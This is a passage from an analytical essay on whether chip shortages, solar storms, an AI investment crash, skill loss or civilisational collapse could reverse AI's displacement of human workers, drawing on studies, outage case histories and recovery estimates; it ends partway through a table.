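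Customers could not quickly buy the same chips elsewhere. Chatham House says a company that changes supplier has to alter its software and have the new design certified. New factories also take years to build. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started, and expects that around 30 percent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be there. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, because American and European factories are expanding.

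AI would probably lose more than 62 percent of its chip supply, because it relies heavily on TSMC. Even so, the stock of chips would stop growing well before it shrank much. If factories kept producing at their 2025 rate, each year they would add about two-thirds of the stock that existed at the end of 2025. If a war removed 90 percent of this output, the rest would still add about 7 percent a year, roughly enough to replace the chips that fail.

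Meanwhile, the installed chips would keep working. The warehouse owner's scheduling software would run as usual the day after the factories closed. She might soon have to pay more for it, as customers competed for scarce computing power. AI companies could free some chips by training fewer new models, and governments might reserve others for their armies. Employers who gained little from AI would give it up first, and some would hire people instead.

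### How fast the installed chips would wear out

If every factory stopped making AI chips and 9 percent of the remaining stock failed each year, a fraction 0.91^t would be left after t years. Half would be gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years.

The 9 percent comes from Meta's report on training its language model Llama 3 with 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, faults in the chips interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Those 220 faults equal about 9 a year for every 100 chips. But a fault can interrupt training without destroying the chip, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

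The best long record of chip failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analysed data on 19,319 of its graphics processors, the type of chip that AI also uses. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer for 1,127 chips and a serious memory error for 3,093, so about 22 percent failed at least once in nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) put the processors' combined running time at more than 100,000 years. With 4,220 failures over that time, the rate was about 4 percent a year.

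*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher rate of 0.3 a year. It also relies on data from Titan, where it says processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That average probably leaves out the processors that never failed. If it covered all of them and the failure rate was constant, more than four-fifths would have failed before Titan closed.

| Share failing each year | Where the rate comes from | Half are gone after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
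|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | First failures on Titan | 17 years | 82 percent | 66 percent |
| 9 percent | Faults while training Llama 3 | 7 years | 62 percent | 39 percent |
| 30 percent | *GATE* | 2 years | 17 percent | 3 percent |

The 17-year figure assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, and it extends far beyond the seven years of data. Modern chips use more power than Titan's, and heat shortens their lives. Modern chips may also fail in different ways. Most of the first failures on Titan were memory errors, but Cui, Ranjan and Jha (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the other chip hardware on a newer system. They also projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to handle failures. A shrinking stock would therefore become harder to use for big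 training runs, which need thousands of chips to work together.

In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The software engineer Sean Goedecke cites this, among other evidence, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* to dispute the common belief that AI chips last three years at most. He traced that belief to an anonymous source quoted in a social media post.

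Owners often scrap chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip can cost more to run than it earns once newer chips are efficient enough. But if a war stopped the supply of new chips, owners would have nothing better to switch to, so they would keep the old ones running.

If Taiwan's factories closed for five years and no others made AI chips, between 62 and 82 percent of the existing stock would survive if 4 to 9 percent of chips failed each year. If the stock then resumed doubling every nine months, it would return to its original size in at most about six months, so nearly all of the delay would come from the closure itself.

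A war over Taiwan would therefore most likely delay displacement. It would first halt the growth of computing power, but displacement would continue until firms ran out of new uses for the chips they had. Displacement would reverse only if the whole world were unable to make advanced chips for a decade or more, which is unlikely because there are factories outside Taiwan.

### Solar storms

Data centres have generators for short power cuts, but a severe solar storm might cause long ones. Such a storm starts when the Sun throws out a cloud of charged gas. If the cloud hits the Earth's magnetic field, it can drive electric currents through power lines. These currents can overheat the grid's large transformers or shut down the grid without lasting damage.

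The best-known solar storm, the Carrington Event of 1859, made telegraph equipment spark. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that some operators disconnected their batteries and sent messages using the storm's current. In March 1989 a weaker storm shut down Quebec's grid and left more than six million people without power for about nine hours. The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in two decades. It caused no major blackout, but it disrupted satellite navigation, and some American farmers had to stop planting because they could not rely on their tractors' guidance systems.

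A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 might occur about once every 150 years, although estimates range from 70 to 600, according to SNRA's *Space Weather*, part of a US government risk assessment. If the average interval is 150 years, the chance of one in any given decade is about 6 percent.

Estimates of the damage vary even more. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2013) estimated that a Carrington-level storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting from 16 days to two years. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) estimated that a once-in-250-years storm would cut power to about 5.7 million Americans and cost $2 billion a day.

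The range is wide partly because experts disagree about how many transformers would fail. The consultant John Kappenman believes a severe storm could destroy large transformers around the world and cause outages lasting years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that only older transformers were likely to suffer damage. GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security could find no source other than Kappenman for the most extreme estimates.

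The length of an outage also depends on whether utilities have spare transformers. The largest transformers take months to make, and American utilities buy most of theirs from abroad, according to Power Magazine. Even installing a spare takes days or weeks. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (2024) assumes that utilities have spares for a third of their large transformers. It finds that a once-in-10,000-year storm would then leave about 1 percent of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years.

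These models calculate how hot transformers become, but not how a failure in one part of a grid can spread to others. A spreading failure could black out far more people, as in Quebec, though operators can usually restart an undamaged grid within hours or days. Because so much is uncertain, the US risk assessment simply assumed an average outage of one month.

A blackout would return little work to people, because most of them also need electricity to do their jobs. Warehouse packers could fill boxes by daylight, but few orders would reach them. Companies would move what work they could to regions with power, where machines would also be running. Data centres could restart once power returned.

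The storms in these studies would therefore cause a delay about as long as the outage. The delay might be longer for new data centres, since they need large transformers and utilities would probably reconnect homes and hospitals first. An outage that covered several continents for years would be a cataclysm, and it would make it harder for people to feed themselves as well as to run their machines.

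### The borrowing behind the boom

A financial crash can happen without any physical damage. Until about 2024, the largest technology companies paid for data centres mainly out of their profits, but in 2026 they have borrowed heavily. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had borrowed $214 billion by October, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). Adding chip makers, electricity companies and other suppliers brings the total to nearly $850 billion. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) puts the figure for technology companies alone at about $500 billion.

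Stronger companies have also taken on risks from weaker ones. According to Mint, the International Monetary Fund has identified 14 deals since 2023 in which large firms lent weaker AI companies roughly $650 billion and bought shares in them for another $300 billion. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $300 billion that its customers borrowed to buy its chips. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to repay its customers' debts at the same time.

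Investors are already worried about CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* explains that CoreWeave's customers can leave long before its data centre leases end. In October, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60 percent chance of one within five years. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent.

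But AI companies' revenue is also growing quickly. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached an annual rate of nearly $50 billion in September, up from $20 billion in January. Noahpinion's *AI vs. the railroads* (2026) argues that the success of AI coding tools has made an imminent crash less likely, but that the borrowing would make a crash more damaging. Demand may be slowing, however. Businesses that use the payment company Ramp have not increased their AI spending since July, according to Hindustan Times.

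Whether the spending pays off depends partly on how long chips last. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry has accused technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. In the first quarter of 2026, the industry outside China earned $25 billion from AI computing and recorded $21 billion in depreciation, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. If the equipment lasted half as long as the companies assume, depreciation would be about $42 billion, far more than the industry earned. Blockworks doubts that the equipment wears out so quickly, because H100 chips have kept nearly 80 percent of their original value.

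A credit crisis would not stop the biggest companies from building. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* cites a forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would together generate nearly $700 billion in cash from their operations in 2026. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which can't build without loans, would have to stop much sooner.

### What a crash would leave behind

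Earlier crashes ruined investors but left useful equipment. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s produced a network of about 6,000 miles. In the United States, about a third of railway companies went bankrupt after the crash of 1873, and the survivors bought the failed companies' lines cheaply. American telecommunications firms that laid optical fibre in the 1990s also failed, and the cheap capacity they left helped the next generation of internet companies.

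People kept adopting the internet even as investors lost money on it. The Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its March 2000 peak. But the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005, according to the Pew Research Center.

Chips don't last as long as railway track or optical fibre, which can last for decades. If nobody bought new chips for ten years, an annual failure rate of 4 to 9 percent would leave 39 to 66 percent of them working, and those would be ten years out of date. The buildings, cooling equipment and power connections would last longer. Goedecke estimates that these and other costs outside the servers make up 30 to 50 percent of spending on data centres. Trained AI models do not wear out, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

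Bankruptcy would also make the surviving chips cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 sold for about $25,000. Over five years of use, that is $5,000 a year. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $1,000 a year. The owner must earn $6,000 a year from the chip, plus enough to cover staff and the building. A buyer who gets it from a bankrupt company for $5,000 and also uses it for five years needs only $2,000 a year on top of those overheads, so she could charge customers much less and still make a profit.

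The warehouse owner might then find AI cheaper after the crash than before. But if AI companies had been using investors' money to sell their services for less than they cost to run, prices would rise after the crash, and some employers would go back to people. Goedecke believes that running existing models is profitable, but outsiders can't easily check this because AI companies publish few details of their costs.

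A crash would probably delay new models more than it reduced the use of old ones. Training requires large sums before a model earns anything, while existing models already bring in money. Laboratories might lose several years of progress, but displacement would continue with the models already available. Employers might also use a recession to reorganise, as some American firms seem to have done after 2008.

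An investment crash would delay both the development and the use of AI, though it would probably delay use for less time. Both could stop if lenders stayed away for a decade and the old chips wore out. But as chips became scarcer, the price of computing would rise until somebody could profit from making new ones. The displacement of humans would reverse only if customers, as well as investors, permanently lost interest in automation.

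### Judging a new shortage, blackout or crash

After the loss of a chip factory, the stock of machines will still grow if the remaining factories can make more chips each year than fail. Otherwise, the stock will shrink slowly, for roughly as long as it takes to build new factories.

The rental price of old chips is evidence of whether people still want to automate. A sharp rise after a war or an embargo would mean that customers were competing for the remaining machines and would buy more as soon as they could. A sharp fall after a financial crash could mean either that computing had become plentiful or that customers had stopped wanting it. Whether the chips are still running helps distinguish the two. If bankrupt companies' data centres reopen under new owners, displacement can continue.

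To estimate how long a blackout would delay displacement, it is more useful to count the large transformers destroyed and the spares available than the people without power on the first night. A loss of chips, electricity or investment could plausibly reverse displacement only if it outlasted the surviving machines and affected every country that could replace them.

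## Whether people could take the work back

An incident that stops the machines reverses displacement only if people can do the machines' work. Suppose the warehouse has lost both its packing robots and the software that decided what to stock. The owner could soon have people packing again, because the job takes about a week to learn. Deciding what to stock takes years to learn, so she would need experienced buyers and trainee jobs in which new buyers could learn from them. But she stopped offering those jobs when she began using the software.

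The buyers would also need past sales figures and suppliers' prices in a form they could read. If these exist only in a database that no longer runs, the buyers would have to work from memory. The warehouse would also need enough buyers to handle everything it now ships.

### Why a late shock could be worse

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined people living alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and entertainment. They have forgotten that humans built it and treat it almost as a god. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them. When the Machine's repair apparatus breaks down, nobody can fix it. The people underground die, and those living on the surface are left to rebuild. One character is certain that nobody will start the Machine again, but the story ends without showing whether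 he is right.

Many readers met a similar argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted it from a book by Ray Kurzweil, who had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but thought the argument had some merit. In this argument, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make well, and people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the same passage, Kaczynski allows that people might keep control instead.

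The timing of a shock could matter. Suppose, for example, that a region has 1,000 buyers when software takes over their work. Each year 5 percent of them retire or lose the skill, nobody trains new ones, and the amount of buying needed grows by 3 percent.

| Years since the software took over | Buyers who can still do the job | Buyers the work would need | Share of the work they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
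| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 5 | 774 | 1,159 | 67 percent |
| 10 | 599 | 1,344 | 45 percent |
| 20 | 358 | 1,806 | 20 percent |
| 30 | 215 | 2,427 | 9 percent |

The share halves about every nine years. Training 50 new buyers a year would keep their number at 1,000. Much of the danger therefore comes from nobody paying for that training.

People would suffer more without the machines after a late shock than after an early one, so they would also have a stronger reason to restart them. A late shock would therefore be less likely to end in a reversal, unless restarting was impossible.

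### Whether experienced people lose their skills

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to detect growths. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 they performed without AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

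The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The patients also differed somewhat before and after, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

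A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill when doctors went back to working without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, covers 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

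The Norwegian trial is closer to what would happen after a shock, because its doctors lost the AI completely, while the Polish doctors still used it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. However, the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

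*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or a design that can't rule out other causes. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the nine main studies the review appraised, further weakens the case for lasting loss.

Research on airline pilots suggests that some parts of a skill fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation switched off. Most could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If this is true of other work, people may find it harder to take back decisions than manual tasks.

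Manual flying skills can fade too. In a test of 126 airline pilots that Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported in 2016, long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Neither study measured the same pilots before and after years of using an autopilot, so both are weaker evidence than a trial would be. But they support the usual remedy of having pilots fly by hand regularly.

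### Whether beginners still learn

The doctors in both colonoscopy studies had learned to find growths before they used AI. Their successors may not learn to do it without AI, and they would have to do the work in a reversal that lasted a generation. Experiments on beginners often have a stronger design, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI, but most have lasted minutes or hours.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, this half averaged 50 percent and the other half 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. Shen did the work in a programme run by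 Anthropic, where Tamkin works, so the company published a result unfavourable to its own product.

How programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent, compared with 39 percent for those who left all the coding to it. But the programmers chose how to use it, and the keener ones may have asked more questions.

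A larger set of experiments shows how much a result can depend on how participants are excluded. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They got 57 percent of the next three problems right, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 participants, the researchers instead based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent.

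Studies lasting longer than one session have produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 percent lower in an exam without it, while those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 participants, people who had used an assistant later scored higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the companies that see how millions of people use it don't measure what those people can do without it.

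Studies that don't assign AI at random are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for elite contests.

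Students who use AI may also remember less of their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. The students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, people who remember less of their code may find it harder to repair a system after its AI tools fail.

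Beginners also need jobs to practise in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records that employers were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If that continues, there will be fewer experienced people in those occupations in twenty years, even if AI turns out to be a good teacher.

### What people did when systems failed

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. At some Indian airports, staff wrote boarding passes by hand. Many family doctors in England lost their appointment and records systems, and the health service fell back on paper notes and handwritten prescriptions.

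These methods kept part of each service going. As in the pilot study, the decisions were harder to take back than the manual work. A clerk can write a boarding pass in a minute, but nobody could easily replace the software that airlines used to work out which crew should be where. Delta Air Lines had enough pilots and cabin crew, but its crew-tracking software couldn't process all the changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered sooner.

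CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of the affected computers were working again by 25 July. Airlines and doctors went back to using them as soon as they could. Microsoft began changing Windows so that security software could run outside its core and a fault in that software would do less damage. The outage therefore delayed automated work by days and slightly changed how companies build software.

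The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 also disabled the equipment people would have used to take over from machines. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 pm. Police officers directed traffic, and some shops took cash and added up bills by hand. Hospitals ran on generators and postponed routine treatment. Electric trains had no manual substitute, and rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains in Spain. Phone networks failed in many places as mast batteries ran down, which made it harder to organise anything else.

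Engineers restored the grid using hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, along with connections to France and Morocco. Nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning, and shops went back to taking cards. Three weeks later, the Dutch central bank advised people to keep 70 euros in cash for each adult, enough for about three days. This cash would help people get through the next failure, but keeping it doesn't reduce card use in the meantime.

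Both outages were too short to show whether people could run these services permanently. Staff can work long hours for a day or two, and patients can wait a week for a routine operation. Employers also had no reason to recruit or train people, because they expected the machines back.

### Relearning a skill the Navy had dropped

One reply to Forster is that people can relearn a lost skill. The US Navy has done this with celestial navigation, in which a sailor works out a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angles of the Sun and stars above the horizon. Satellite navigation is far more accurate and works under cloud. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the older method in 2000 and that the Naval Academy removed it in 2006. The Los Angeles Times (2015) dates the end of the Academy's full course to the late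 1990s, so the Academy may have dropped only the remainder in 2006.

The Navy changed its mind mainly because it feared cyberattacks on electronic navigation, though Arneson notes that ordinary faults are more likely to cause a failure. It restored celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, and the Academy followed in 2015. An officer at the Academy explained that satellite navigation had no backup.

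The Academy's students get only three hours of classes on the subject, although nearly 600 a year also see it practised on summer cruises. The magazine Ocean Navigator compares this with 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice at the Navy's Surface Warfare School. Three hours can teach the principles, but students probably need more training to guide a warship across an ocean.

The case shows that an organisation can recover a skill after a gap of ten or fifteen years, but the Navy did so under easy conditions. It still had textbooks, sextants and older officers who had learned the method, and it could teach students while satellites guided the ships. It also wanted the skill only as a backup, so it needed far fewer hours of skilled work than if officers had given up satellite navigation. Even this backup needs regular upkeep, because each nautical almanac gives the positions of the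 Sun, planets and stars for only one year.

After a real loss of machines, the people who still had a skill would have to do the work and teach it at the same time. Suppose each of them can train k beginners over T years, and the beginners then become teachers too. The number of skilled people grows by a factor of 1 + k in each period, so reaching the number needed takes

T × log(number needed / number left) / log(1 + k) years.

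If 1,000 buyers are needed, 100 are left and each can train two others every three years, the region would have enough after about 6.3 years. If only ten are left, it would take about 12.6 years. If nobody is left, people would have to learn from records and by trial and error, which the formula doesn't cover. A few surviving experts would therefore make a large difference, even if they could do only a tiny share of the work themselves.

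But machines might return before people had learned the work. At its old pace of growth, the chip industry could make up a 90 percent loss in about two and a half years. Most of the new buyers would still be in training then, and the warehouse owner would have little reason to keep paying to train them.

### Judging whether people could take over

How recently people did the work without machines gives a rough idea of how many could still do it. An organisation that practises manual operation every year is better prepared than one with an untested written plan. For work that takes years to learn, the number of trainees is a better guide than the number of experienced staff, who may all be close to retirement.

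The share of normal output that staff produce by hand during an outage shows how much manual capacity is left. The task that limits them also matters, since a company may have enough people to do the manual work but nobody who can coordinate it.

How employers fill the jobs after the incident is evidence of how long they expect to need people. Overtime and temporary contracts suggest that they are waiting until they can use the machines again. A reversal becomes more plausible if they start paying for multi-year apprenticeships and keep the apprentices on after the machines are available again.

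## Collapse of civilisation and what would follow

A civilisation collapses when it loses most of its specialised production and the institutions that organised it, and doesn't regain them for decades. People then lose both their machines and the means of replacing them, so a collapse could reverse displacement where a smaller shock would only delay it. The survivors' descendants might still automate again, and that possibility needs separate evidence.

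### Whether a collapse would end displacement

Hanson (2007), an economist, defines social collapse in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. He points out that electricity, water, transport and food supply depend on one another, so a long failure of one can stop the rest. People also cooperate less when they doubt they have a future together. A judge who normally refuses bribes may take one when his life is at stake. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, and stop investing in anything a thief could take.

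Survivors would have to do much of the machines' work by hand. Farms provide just over 1 percent of American jobs today. In a draft on recovery from collapse, written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez estimates that with good pre-industrial methods one farm worker could support five other people. At least a sixth of the survivors would therefore have to farm, and probably far more at first. People would also again decide what to plant, store and trade.

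If the collapse lasted for a generation, it would reverse the displacement of humans by machines, because people would do a larger share of the work, though in a much smaller economy. Few of them would return to the jobs that machines had taken. Warehouse jobs would not come back because nobody would be ordering next-day deliveries, and people could not do a data centre's calculations by hand.

The result would be different if some industrial countries survived. They would have machines to sell and, if they chose, weapons to impose their terms, as Perry's ships did in Japan. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter doubts that a future collapse would leave such survivors. According to Butterick's summary in *The collapse of complex societies*, Tainter reasons that complex societies now cover the planet and depend on one another, so the next collapse will be global.

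### How many people might survive

Hanson reports that many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which the chance of an event that kills more than s people is

P = k × s^(−α).

The smaller α is, the more common the largest events are relative to small ones. Published estimates put α at 0.41 for deaths in war, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 39 percent as common (10^(−0.41) ≈ 0.39). For terrorist attacks α is 1.4, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 4 percent as common. If the pattern for wars continues at the largest sizes, most expected war deaths come from rare wars that kill a large share of humanity. Nobody has observed such a war, so this extrapolates well beyond the data.

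Hanson also had to guess how the pattern ends when an event could kill everyone. If people hardly differ in their ability to survive, a strong enough event kills them all, and he puts the chance of that at roughly 1 in 1,000 each year. If they differ a lot, for instance in where they live and what they have stored, the number of survivors is

T / (1 + S/T),

where T is the population and S is the number the event would kill if the population were unlimited. An event with S equal to T kills half of humanity. With S equal to 99 times T, 1 percent survive. To leave only 100 of 8 billion people alive, S would have to be about 80 million times the population. The yearly chance of an event that kills everyone is then less than 1 in 3 million.

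The two estimates differ more than 3,000-fold because of one assumption about how much people vary. Since people live in very different places and obtain food in different ways, the second estimate is probably closer to the truth for most disasters. A collapse would therefore be much more likely to leave millions of people alive than a few hundred. But in Hanson's example of a near-extinction, only one in fifty survivors of the initial event also survives the social collapse that follows.

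### Nuclear war and food

A large nuclear war would destroy cities and might also ruin harvests far from the fighting. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled wars that produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, assuming that countries would stop trading food. In the smallest war, global calorie production from crops and fish fell by about 7 percent within five years. In the largest, between the United States and Russia, it fell by about 90 percent, and more than 5 billion people could starve.

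The amount of soot is in dispute. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that much less soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for years. Robock's group replied that the simulation used an area with too little to burn. A 2025 report from the US National Academies identified large uncertainties at each stage, from the fires to the effect on food supplies.

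The number of deaths would also depend on how people responded. Morgan Rivers and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if countries kept trading, they could in principle prevent most of the famine by rationing food, feeding people with crops normally grown for livestock and fuel, moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator and growing seaweed. Governments have done little to prepare for this. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the island countries most likely to keep feeding their people.

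Australia and New Zealand don't make advanced chips. If they survived a nuclear war with their power stations intact, they could run their existing AI systems until the chips wore out, perhaps over ten or twenty years. They would find it easier to keep tractors and mills working. The war might therefore return office work to people there while machines continued to do most of the farming. Farther north, where fighting had destroyed the grid and frost had killed the crops, survivors might lose both AI and farm machinery.

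### What earlier collapses took away

Several earlier collapses lasted long enough to count as reversals. Around 1200 BC, fire destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece. Palace officials had used a script called Linear B, mainly to keep accounts of goods, land and workers. Few other people could write, and once the palaces had gone, nobody needed the accounts. The Greeks never returned to Linear B. They went without writing for about 400 years, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians of the eastern Mediterranean and used it for poetry and law as well as trade.

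The Western Roman Empire is a closer comparison because its workshops made goods on a large scale. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how Britain lost mass-produced pottery, roof tiles and everyday coins after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century. For roughly 300 years, potters there shaped pots by hand instead of on a wheel. This is one of the few clear cases of people taking work back from a machine, but the machine was very simple, and the potters made cruder pots for a much poorer population.

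People later mechanised again. Millers were using water power in England by the end of the seventh century, and in 1086 the Domesday survey recorded about 6,000 mills. Town life also returned, often on new sites.

Some of the decline came before the empire fell. Roman silver smelting released lead, which settled in Greenland's ice. Joseph McConnell and colleagues found in 2018 that this pollution dropped sharply at about the time of a plague that began in AD 165, three centuries before the last western emperor lost power. Pollution levels took more than 500 years to recover. The lead mainly reflects silver refining, so it can't measure how much other work people did.

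These cases could make recovery from a global collapse look too easy. The Greeks borrowed their alphabet from neighbours who had kept writing, and the British could relearn how to use the potter's wheel from the continent. After a worldwide collapse there might be no neighbours to learn from.

Examples from small, isolated societies could mislead in the other direction. Rodriguez cites the people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific, who lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. The notes to William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) discuss peoples whom rising seas cut off after the last glacial period. By about 7,000 years ago, the inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had no boats that could make the dangerous crossing, and they eventually died out. Isolated regions tended to fall further behind larger ones, partly because fewer people had new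 ideas and nobody could bring ideas from elsewhere. Hundreds of millions of survivors spread across continents would have far more chances to preserve a skill than a few hundred islanders had.

### Estimates of recovery

Hanson assumes that about 100 people living close together could save humanity from extinction. They couldn't run an industrial economy, or perhaps even farms, and would have to start by hunting and gathering. He thinks their descendants would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, at about the pace of past farming societies. By his account, the number of farmers used to double every thousand years. At that rate, growing from 100 people to a billion would take about 23 doublings, or 23,000 years. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, as it can where land is plentiful, it would take only about 1,600 years. Learning how to run an industrial society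 could then take longer than producing enough people for one.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) judge that survivors of a collapse would probably keep farming or start again. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have better crops than the first farmers did. Industry began only once, in Britain, and historians variously credit the country's combination of expensive labour and cheap energy, its scientific culture and its institutions. China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced farming societies that never industrialised. If a catastrophe ended industry, Baum and colleagues think it would be about as likely never to return as to return. They drew their probability curves by hand to show that the estimates were tentative.

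Rodriguez is much more optimistic. She starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories. If industry has the same chance of starting in any year and the average wait is m years, the chance that it starts within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

If m is 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that industry would take between about 500 and 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, she assumes that Britain was lucky and puts the average at about 90,000 years. She then estimates that surviving goods and knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. The table shows the chance that industry would have returned after different periods, using those multipliers and her two averages.

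| Average wait before any speed-up | Speed-up | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
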